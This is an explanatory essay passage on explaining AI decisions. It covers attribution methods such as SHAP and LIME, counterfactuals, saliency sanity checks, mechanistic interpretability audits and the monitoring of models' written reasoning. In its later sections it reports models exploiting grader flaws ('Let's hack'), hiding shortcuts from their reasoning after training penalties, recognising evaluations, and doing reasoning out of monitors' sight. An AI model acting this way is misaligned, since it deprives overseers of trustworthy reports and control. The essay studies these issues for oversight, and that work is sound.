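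Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three desirable properties. The attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof gives SHAP a stronger theoretical basis than LIME, but it does not determine which baseline to use.

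The exact calculation requires a score for every combination of features. Three features have eight combinations, but forty have over a trillion, so software estimates the values from a sample of them. It also commonly assumes that the features are independent, so it may test applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience.

### Counterfactual search: the smallest change that would help

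*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining a decision by what would have changed it. In the paper's example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells him that it would have approved the loan if he had earned £45,000. The CJEU later suggested that a court could find similar information sufficient in a case like CK's.

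The search resembles training in reverse. Training adjusts the weights to fit the data, whereas the search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data. It looks for the altered input x′ that minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the network's score for the altered data, y′ is the target score, and d measures how far the altered data is from the real data. The number λ sets how much hitting the target matters compared with staying close. The program raises λ until the score is near enough to the target.

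In the credit example, suppose the target score is 80 and each changed fact counts as a distance of 1. Leaving the data alone misses the target by 50 points, which gives a loss of 2,500λ. Changing only the debt hits the target and gives a loss of 1. Once λ exceeds 0.0004, changing only the debt has the lowest loss, so the explanation is that the applicant would have scored 80 and got the loan if their debt had been low.

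The program should accept any score that passes, rather than search for the score closest to the pass mark. If a programmer entered the pass mark of 60 as the target, the search could recommend low debt together with a late payment, because the resulting score of 70 is closer to 60 than 80 is.

The suggested changes also depend on how the search measures distance from the original input. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. With a simple distance, the search produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search gave one student an earlier grade average of −1.6. Adjusting the distance for how widely each feature varies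 kept the grades realistic.

The counterfactual search changed black students' race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. It did not change white students' race, even though the network was the same. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that when a counterfactual leaves a feature unchanged, this is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

The great advantage of counterfactuals is that anyone with access to the network can check them by running it on the altered data. They are less useful for images, because changes too small to see may alter the network's label for a photograph. An accurate list of those changes would not help anyone understand the decision.

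### Why explanations disagree

The table brings together the explanations of the same refusal.

| Method | Stable income | Debt | No late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, weight halves with each change | 30 | 40 for low debt | 10 |
| SHAP, all-zero baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| SHAP, all-one baseline | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| SHAP, average of past applicants | 13.75 | −21.25 | 5 |
| Counterfactual search | No change | Low debt would give a score of 80 | No change |

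LIME's figure for debt is positive because it estimates what low debt would add, while SHAP's figures are for the high debt she has. The remaining differences arise because the methods test different things, such as whether debt made her score worse than that of someone with no advantages, or whether less debt would have got her the loan.

Practitioners often find that explanation methods conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a refused loan application where a bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

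One study applied six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. For a network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where every word is a feature. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the eleven most important words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, but methods that scored individual pixels hardly agreed.

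Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who worked with or studied machine learning, and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. This is worrying for a bank's customers, because a bank that can choose between methods can choose the explanation most convenient for itself, much as it can with counterfactuals.

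*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That would make the explanations less confusing, but methods can agree and still be wrong. It would probably help more if the bank had to say which question its explanation answers and, for SHAP, which baseline it used.

### Heat maps that ignore the network

For images, explanations usually take the form of heat maps, like the one for the pneumonia network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods of making these maps. In one test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and made new maps at each stage. If a map shows what the network has learned, it should change as the weights are replaced. In another test, they trained a network to memorise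 shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed the tests. So did GradCAM, which works from one of the network's later layers. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, failed, as did a related method. Guided Backprop's maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained network.

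Another popular method, Integrated Gradients, had mixed results. A viewer could still make out the bird from a photograph in the heat map after several parts of the network had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped matching the original almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that judging a heat map by eye can be misleading. For example, a radiologist might trust a map because it picks out the edges of a lung, even though an edge detector could do the same.

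Guided Backprop passed a later test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). The test used pictures that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop highlighted the right one. Whether a method passes therefore depends partly on the pictures, so one failure does not prove a method useless for every task. But a pass on artificial pictures is only modest evidence in a method's favour, because nobody knows what the correct heat map for a real X-ray looks like.

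### Can an attribution show what would change the decision?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using a feature's SHAP value to predict what would happen if the feature changed, as people often do, is sometimes no better than guessing. The result also applies to Integrated Gradients and to any other method whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and which treats each feature separately when the model has no interactions between features.

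A feature's Shapley value does not always show how changing that feature would change a network's score. If a network scores applicants on income alone, the Shapley value for income is the applicant's score minus the average score. Two such networks could both give an applicant 40 and both average 40 over all applicants, so that income gets a value of 0 in each. Yet near her income, one network's score could rise with income while the other's falls. Someone who saw only the 0 could not tell which network had produced it, or whether earning a little more would help her.

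Bilodeau and colleagues proved that two models can have the same SHAP or Integrated Gradients attribution for a feature but respond differently to small changes in it. Such pairs exist for any attribution value and any two kinds of local behaviour, provided the features take more than a few values and the models are moderately flexible, as neural networks are. The proof concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could predict which way the output would move if a feature changed, or whether it would move much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

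The theorem does not strictly apply to the credit example, because that example has only yes-or-no features, but the zero for debt under the all-zero baseline could lead readers to the same mistake of thinking that debt has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who made this mistake in a study of cancer trials. The researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain rules about who could join a trial had no effect on survival.

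Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network on altered inputs to find out. For the refused applicant, a single run with low debt is enough. For ten features that can take any value, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a noticeable response to small changes over 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output never changes too abruptly. That many runs is practical for most credit models.

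*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail, even for very simple functions, when some features are correlated. It recommends attributing importance to groups of features instead. For example, a bank could report the joint effect of salary, savings and spending.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) is more encouraging. It judges an explanation by how well someone could reconstruct the model's predictions from it. On tabular data, it finds that these reconstructions come close to the original. This is compatible with the impossibility results, because an explanation can describe a model's general trends well and still mislead one person about what to do next. The test also doesn't reward an explanation for describing interactions, such as the one behind the refusal in the credit example.

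### Models built to deceive

A dishonest bank might build a model that discriminates but whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built such models in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, using three real datasets, including the COMPAS records. The models discriminated by race or sex. The deception is possible because both methods learn about a model from artificial inputs, and a model can behave differently on those than on real people's data.

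An auditor who suspects discrimination should therefore not rely on a company's own explanations. Comparing the model's decisions about real people from different groups, as ProPublica did, avoids this trick because it uses no artificial inputs.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten methods by how well they might support the Act's explanation duties. A legal expert among them identified the qualities each article requires, such as faithfulness, stability and brevity. ChatGPT first rated every method from 1 to 5 on each quality, and the researchers then reviewed these ratings against the published literature and changed every one.

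SHAP came first for Article 86, which entitles affected people to an explanation. Its score of 0.80 out of 1 is the average of its ratings for faithfulness (5/5), robustness (4/5) and brevity (3/5). Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, came next with 0.68. The same calculation gives 0.67 for DiCE, a counterfactual method, and 0.40 for LIME. SHAP also came first for the technical file under Article 11 and for the duties to deployers and overseers under Articles 13 and 14.

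Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove legal compliance. To comply, a company would also need proper human oversight, documentation and control of its data. The ratings are judgements that are meaningful only in comparison with those of the other methods, and the results depend on context and careful implementation. The researchers found that modest changes to the legal weights did not alter the rankings, but they did not report a similar check on the ratings, which are more open to dispute.

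The most doubtful mark is SHAP's perfect one for faithfulness, which implies that SHAP identifies all the features that influence a decision and no others. In the credit example, SHAP with an all-zero baseline assigns zero to the one feature that could have changed the outcome, and experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that similar failures are common in real networks. Article 86 also covers how people used the system's output, which a list of Shapley values would not show.

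### Should banks use a model that people can understand?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining opaque models is the wrong goal when a decision can seriously affect someone's life. A completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so the opaque model would be unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and the people affected do not know whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

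An approximation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features. ProPublica built a simple formula to approximate the COMPAS scores. The formula used race, but Rudin objects that this does not show that COMPAS does, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. Her objection does not affect ProPublica's separate comparison of error rates, which needs no assumptions about how the program works.

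Rudin argues that understandable models need not be less accurate than the opaque ones many people accept for the sake of accuracy, at least when the data are tables of meaningful facts such as age, income and past convictions. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods she compared differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped much more than the choice of method, because it led the team to correct mistakes in the data. Similarly, a model with three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as the commercial program COMPAS.

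Simple models are also easier to use correctly. If clerks get 1% of answers wrong, about three quarters of 137-question COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin suspects that opaque models remain in use partly because it is hard to make money from a rule that anyone can copy.

The credit example supports her argument. If the bank published its four-term formula, the applicant could see that she needed low debt, and that it would add 50 points to her score but only 20 to the score of someone without a stable income. None of the explanations in the table shows all of this.

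The best reply to Rudin is that readable models are sometimes less accurate, and that explanations of opaque models can recover most of what readable ones would have shown. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the opaque model, given one case of each outcome, ranked the two correctly 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the readable model. A bank that used the opaque model with explanations would keep the extra accuracy and lose little insight into the general trends. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews research on both sides. Opaque models were more accurate across 16 tasks in drug research, but by a limited amount. A study of real policy problems found no direct trade-off, but also that readable models were not inherently easier to explain.

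Some models meant to be readable are hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, notes that models that add up scores for single features and pairs of features, like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, can produce graphs too irregular for a practitioner to check against what is known. Koike's simpler version came close to their accuracy on six datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be interpretable. It beat other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and matched opaque models on some.

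For credit scoring and similar decisions, Rudin has the stronger case. An accuracy gain of a percentage point or two could still be worthwhile if it prevented deaths, but a lender should have to show that its opaque model outperforms an interpretable one on the lender's own data before asking applicants to accept an approximate explanation. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise finds additive models competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets.

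Her case is weaker for images and text. She believes that image networks can be made partly interpretable without losing accuracy, but a few readable rules cannot replace a large language model. Listing the important words in a prompt would not explain much about why an AI agent decided to break into another company's systems, so its overseers need a different kind of evidence.

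## Can overseers rely on a model's internals or its written reasoning?

Overseers who want to know why an advanced AI model did something can study the activity inside its network or read the reasoning it wrote before it acted. Researchers have traced some kinds of behaviour to particular parts of a network, but their results depend on choices that nobody has standardised. Written reasoning is much easier to use and has exposed real misconduct. But it can leave out what drove an answer, and tests published in late 2026 suggest that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

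### Activation patching

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the procedure a network follows internally by studying the activations its neurons pass to one another. To find out which activations matter, researchers often use activation patching, in which they copy an activation from one run into another and measure how much the output changes.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe the usual procedure. A researcher picks a clean prompt that produces the behaviour she is studying and a corrupted prompt that does not. She runs the network on both, then repeats the corrupted run with one component, k, set to its value from the clean run. The component's score is:

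Δ(k) = F(corrupted run with k patched) − F(corrupted run)

F is the chosen measure of the behaviour, such as the score the network gives a particular answer. Researchers usually take a large Δ(k) as evidence that k contributes to the behaviour.

The ten-weight toy network that finds the smaller of two numbers is small enough to patch by hand. After the first number, neuron A holds that number if it is positive, and neuron B holds its size if it is negative. Let F be the network's score for the first position, which is always the second number minus the first. F is 2 for the clean input (3, then 5) and −2 for the corrupted input (5, then 3). If a researcher copies A's value after the first number, 3, from the clean run into the corrupted run, the network in effect compares 3 with 3. F rises from −2 to 0, so neuron A scores 2. Copying B changes nothing, because B is 0 in both runs.

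| Clean input | Corrupted input | Δ for A | Δ for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 5 | 5, then 3 | 2 | 0 |
| −4, then 1 | 1, then −4 | 1 | 4 |

A second pair of inputs reverses the ranking. Both rows are correct measurements of the same network, but a researcher who tried only the first pair would conclude that B does nothing at this stage. In the second row, patching B leaves the network with A at 1 and B at 4, a state no real input could produce because the first number would have to be both positive and negative. Lan and colleagues warn that patching experiments can push a network into unnatural states like this and so produce spurious scores. The choice of F can also change which components appear important.

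Researchers use these scores to propose a circuit, a set of components that they think implements the behaviour. High scores are not enough to establish one. They should also check that every component in the circuit is necessary:

D(C without k) > D(C), for every k in C

D measures how far the circuit's behaviour differs from the whole network's on a set of test inputs. If those inputs were all positive, B's early value would fail this check and the researcher would leave it out. The resulting circuit would match the network perfectly on her tests, but given −4 and then −1, it would wrongly pick −1 as the smaller.

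### Splitting activations into features

Patching a single neuron in a large network is often uninformative, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore try to rewrite the activations as a sum of features, each of which they hope will stand for one concept:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

In this formula, a is the list of activations, each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each f is the strength of that pattern for the current input. Usually a second, simpler network learns the patterns from many examples. Training brings the sum close to a while keeping most of the strengths at zero. There can be many more patterns than neurons.

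Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and the available patterns are medicine (1, 0), law (0, 1) and money (0.6, 0.8). The activations equal 3 × medicine + 4 × law, and also 5 × money. The method selects the second answer because it uses one pattern instead of two. That is probably right for a text about interest rates and wrong for one about a malpractice suit. Choosing the answer with fewer patterns relies on an assumption about how the network organises information, which the arithmetic can't confirm.

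People then have to name each feature, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it, and a plausible name can be wrong. Lan and colleagues mention a fault called absorption, in which a feature fails to activate on cases it should cover because another feature activates instead. For example, a feature that seems to represent fraud might not activate on insurance fraud if a more specific feature does. An auditor who searched a model's activity for the fraud feature would then miss those cases. Lan and colleagues recommend measuring how many known cases a feature detects, then intervening on the network to find out why it misses the rest.

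### What developers use internals for

The simplest of these tools is a probe, a small formula that estimates from activations whether some concept is present. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of AI reviewers and human responders. Probes suit this role because the network has already produced the activations, so checking them takes little extra computation.

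A probe can easily learn the wrong thing. If its training examples of deception are mostly about finance and its honest examples are mostly about cooking, it may learn to detect finance instead of deception, and it would still be very accurate on similar examples. Researchers can test for this by changing the supposed deception signal inside the network and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

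Auditors also examine a model's internals before release for signs of worrying behaviour that ordinary tests have missed. Probes are mature enough for routine use, but feature decomposition and circuit analysis are still largely experimental in such audits. An unexpected feature can be a good reason to run more tests, but finding none is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the methods can miss features.

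### Two accounts of the same network

Peer review has not been enough to show which explanations are right. In 2023 and 2024, two teams published conflicting peer-reviewed accounts of how one type of small network works.

The networks had learned to combine rearrangements of five cards. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. The network receives two and has to output the one that is equivalent to doing both in order. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, and mathematicians understand the subject completely, so a network like this ought to be about as easy to explain as any. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and in effect multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues studied the same task and concluded that the networks sort rearrangements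 into families called cosets, such as all those that move the first card to third place.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had overlooked. The network learns a small set of vectors, which one can picture as arrows, and each rearrangement of the cards merely swaps these arrows among themselves. For five cards, one such set consists of five evenly spaced arrows. The matrices in the first account are what move the arrows, and the rearrangements that send an arrow to the same place form one of the families in the second. The network scores each candidate answer z by adding together several calculations of this form:

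score(z) = −Σ (b · Rb′) × max(0, a · (b − b′))

The sum runs over every pair of arrows b and b′, and a is a fixed vector. R is the rearrangement by which z differs from the right answer, so it does nothing if z is right. The simplest case has two cards, which a rearrangement either leaves alone or swaps. The arrows are +1 and −1, and a can be 1. Only the pair b = +1, b′ = −1 contributes, because the second factor is zero for every other pair. If z is right, R leaves b′ at −1 and the score is −(1 × −1) × 2 = 2. If z is wrong, R flips b′ to +1 and the score is −(1 × 1) × 2 = −2.

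Wu and colleagues then put their explanation through an unusually strict test. They turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program builds an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes, and calculates how far the right answer leads on each question. It also calculates the most the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If that difference is too small to overturn the lead, the real network must get the question right. A false explanation cannot inflate the guarantee, because the program checks the explanation against the real network's weights.

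For five cards, the program ran three times faster than trying every question, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The two earlier explanations on their own yielded no useful guarantee. This is strong evidence that the new explanation is better, though it may still be incomplete for the other 55% of the networks.

Lan and colleagues draw a bleaker lesson from the case. Both of the earlier teams were partly right, but their methods were too different to compare their conclusions directly, and a hospital or regulator reading either paper would have had no warning of this. To the field's credit, a third team settled the dispute, but it needed a form of proof that researchers have so far managed only for very small networks.

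### When several circuits fit

Further research can't always settle such a dispute, because more than one explanation may fit, as with the 85 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in one tiny network. A circuit that reproduces a behaviour may therefore be only one of many possible explanations.

Suppose an AI agent asks permission before it deletes a file, and auditors find two circuits that each reproduce this habit. One responds to the word "delete" and the other to the prospect of losing data. They agree on every test prompt that contains the word. But if the agent has to overwrite a file, the first circuit predicts that it will go ahead and the second predicts that it will ask. The auditors could tell the circuits apart by testing cases where they disagree, but if they had stopped at the first circuit that passed their tests, they would not have known to look for such cases.

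Stricter tests of whether a circuit matches a network do not entirely solve the problem either. Lan and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that one popular standard, causal abstraction, can become too permissive to be informative unless researchers limit which explanations they accept. This matters most where an explanation must give the actual reason, as under the CJEU's requirement that a company explain the procedure "actually applied" to someone's data.

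### Should there be standards for auditing this research?

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues called on researchers to develop standards for auditing studies of a network's internals. They suggest basic checks, such as running the method on a random network to confirm that it finds nothing there, and reporting results for randomly chosen examples as well as the ones that worked. They also propose an online platform where people could post replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time, and a system that traces each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it.

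Medicine has a comparable scheme, GRADE, for rating the certainty of clinical evidence. GRADE deals with well-established kinds of study, whereas Lan and colleagues accept that researchers do not yet agree on good practice in interpretability. They want the standards to be minimal and open to revision, and they warn against trusting an audit system before people have tested it. They also worry that passing a checklist could make a study seem more rigorous than it is.

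The proposal is sensible, and the basic checks would be useful even without the platform. Standards would make studies easier to compare and might have exposed the conflict over the card networks sooner, but they would not reduce the number of circuits that fit a behaviour. For now, a regulator should treat a developer's claim about its model's internals as a reason to look further, and should ask which prompts and measures the developer tried before choosing the ones it reported.

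### Why written reasoning looks like a record

Reading a model's written reasoning takes no special tools, and a monitor, usually another language model, can do it on a large scale. If the monitor flags something suspicious, the developer can block the action or have someone review it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new opportunity for AI safety. Its co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

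The best argument for relying on written reasoning rests on the design of nearly all advanced language models. A model produces text in small pieces, roughly a word at a time. For each piece, information passes through the network's layers in order, so a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes something down and then reads it. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can perform one step of a calculation. For a task that needs 500 steps in sequence, the model would have to write intermediate results into its text at least four times. On hard tasks, the model therefore needs its written reasoning as working memory. In principle it could use words in a private code, but it has learned from human writing and in practice mostly uses them as people do.

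Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to. This tendency is less dependable, but the reasoning can still reveal misconduct that overseers would otherwise miss.

It also helps that developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and, in the purest form of this training, do not grade the reasoning at all. The reasoning may therefore include things that training would penalize in the answer. This does not apply to an older model that explains itself only because a user asked, since its explanation is part of the output it was trained to make look helpful and harmless.

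Models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in how a task was graded. Korbak and colleagues also report that reading the reasoning has helped researchers notice faulty tests, including some in which the model had memorised the answers or realised it was being tested. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors of AI agents do better when they can read the agent's reasoning than when they see only its actions.

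### What the reasoning leaves out

A model has to write down some of what it needs for a hard task, but not everything that influenced it. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe written reasoning as incomplete. Many harmful acts may also not need lengthy reasoning. For example, an agent can send a confidential file to the wrong person without writing anything about it first.

Researchers can detect some omissions in a model's written reasoning by changing the prompt. Suppose a model answers B when the prompt contains a note suggesting B, and C when the note is removed. The note evidently affected the answer. If the model gives a coherent argument for B that does not mention the note, the argument is at best a partial explanation of the answer, but a reader who saw only the argument would have no reason to doubt it.

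How often a model's written reasoning omits something that mattered depends on the model, the task and what counts as a mention, so there is no general rate. Google reported that in one training run, before a mistake made the problem worse, its model did not mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took.

An incomplete record of an agent's reasoning can still be enough for an overseer. Suppose an agent is about to delete a company's backups, and its record omits most of what influenced it but includes the plan to delete them. The record is a poor explanation of the agent's reasoning, but it gives an overseer the warning she needs. If it included everything except the plan, it would be useless to her. Many researchers therefore measure monitorability instead of faithfulness. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and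 other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

One way to measure monitorability is to test how well a monitor performs. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released code for a score that multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no harmless cases. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a test that is easier to run, in which a language model rates whether the reasoning is readable and whether it covers the steps needed for the answer.

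*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three causes of a low monitorability score: the reasoning lacks the relevant information, contains it in a form nobody can follow, or is clear but misjudged by the monitor. A better monitor can fix the third problem and perhaps some cases of the second, but it can't recover information that the model never wrote down.

### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

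A developer who reads that a model plans to cheat may want to train it not to write such things. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally did something similar, applying a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

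An overseer who relies on a model's reasoning would miss about 11 of every 100 shortcuts at the first rate and about 36 at the second. She would also see far fewer open admissions, so she might well conclude that the training had worked. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues had warned about this kind of training a year earlier. They also pointed to less direct pressures. For example, if people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning, they may favour answers whose reasoning looks good. They do not recommend for or against showing the reasoning to users, because users could report problems, but companies might then train the reasoning to look harmless to avoid embarrassment.

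However, grading a model's reasoning might teach it to reason more safely, or help developers supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. Korbak and colleagues think a large improvement in behaviour could justify a small loss of monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own safety body, agrees in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). That is reasonable in principle, but Google's experience shows how hard it would be to know whether the improvement was real. Once a developer has trained the reasoning, fewer signs of misconduct in it may mean that the model behaves better or only that its reasoning reveals less of the misconduct, and the developer needs other evidence to tell which.

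### Are models becoming harder to monitor?

In March 2026, OpenAI still considered its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor and found that the models struggled to control what they wrote in it. But *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported safety researchers' concern that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, did less of its reasoning in visible text. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) likewise described a model that performed better but was harder to monitor.

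OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing anything down, and how well they can control their written reasoning when asked. Models that were better at predicting text after the first stage of training could do more without writing, and some changes to a network's design had the same effect. Later training by trial and reward could increase models' control over their reasoning, as could training on text written by other models. OpenAI concedes that both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

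This conclusion is uncomfortable because most of the causes are things developers do to make models better. A company could avoid an unusual network design, but it is very unlikely to stop improving its models' ability to predict text.

In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report on how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate, based partly on 25 interviews with experts. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that AISI had since tested advanced models before release and found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had anticipated.

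凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though this was hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

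The mathematics result weakens the best argument for trusting written reasoning, which is that models cannot do hard tasks without it. The argument now holds only for longer tasks. How much this matters depends on how much thought serious misconduct requires. If planning a cyberattack takes a skilled person several days, a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything down probably still has to write down much of the plan. The comparison is rough, because a model may be much better or much worse at silent mathematics than at silent planning.

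Models can also recognise that they may be being tested, which makes oversight harder. 凤凰网 reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Overseers know this only because they could read its reasoning, which is partly an argument for monitoring. But when a model considers that it may be in a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

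AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Overseers can reasonably treat an incriminating passage as a reason to step in, but they should put much less weight on reasoning that looks innocent, particularly when the model could have done the task without writing anything.

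### Can developers keep the reasoning readable?

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers test how monitorable their models are, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to release. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a company could return to an earlier version of the model. Following this advice is voluntary and could be expensive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper and, according to Constantin, has since warned against a race into unmonitorability. Each company has a reason to keep racing if it expects its rivals to, even if all of them would prefer readable models. The EU's code of practice puts some pressure on the companies that sign it because, as Constantin notes, it has them submit the recommended reports to the AI Office.

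Some remedies use more computing power instead of reducing capability. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. A company can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at greater length. The smaller model performs similarly and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run.

Developers may also be able to train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that this training helped models whether or not their reasoning had become less informative, and links the gains to greater faithfulness. The improvement might not survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring, and the problem will get harder as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. But the result suggests that reasoning won't inevitably become less informative. It is also compatible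 with Google's experience, because training a model to be informative is very different from penalising it for what its reasoning reveals.

If written reasoning becomes less useful, overseers will have to rely more on internals, which do not depend on what a model writes. Probes can already do some of this monitoring, but nobody can yet read a plan from a large network's activations as easily as from a written paragraph.

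Overseers can also question the model. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors detect misconduct more easily when they see the reasoning the model writes in response to follow-up questions. An overseer who does this relies on the model's account of itself, and has to check whether that account matches what the model does.

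## How can a robot explain itself by simulating its own actions?

In 2017, a year before the GDPR took effect, the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, founder of the Tokyo company Araya, suggested in Nautilus' *We Need Conscious Robots* that engineers could meet the EU's coming demand for explanations by asking the AI systems themselves. To answer, a machine would need two abilities. The first is metacognition, the ability to monitor and report its own internal states, such as its confidence. The second is what Kanai calls counterfactual information generation, the ability to represent things that are not in front of it, including the results of actions it has not taken. People do this when they sit on the couch and imagine making coffee.

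Kanai considers both abilities ingredients of consciousness, but a robot could use them to explain itself whether or not it was conscious. His team had begun work on each. To develop metacognition, they trained neural networks to communicate to one another how they had done a task, in a language the networks developed themselves, and rewarded them for getting the instructions across. He hoped to extend this to communication with people later. The reward is a doubtful way to produce faithful explanations, because instructions can work without describing what the sender did. For example, someone who walks home by habit can still give a visitor good directions by street name. To develop the second ability, the team built simulated agents that drove a truck, and some of them worked out how to climb a hill without being instructed to. Neither project had yet produced an explanation that a person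 could use.

Roboticists have built more concrete versions of the second ability, though few were designed to explain a robot's actions. In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) reviewed causal explanation in robotics and found far fewer proposals for explaining a plan that a robot did not carry out than for explaining one that it did.

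### Trying each action in simulation first

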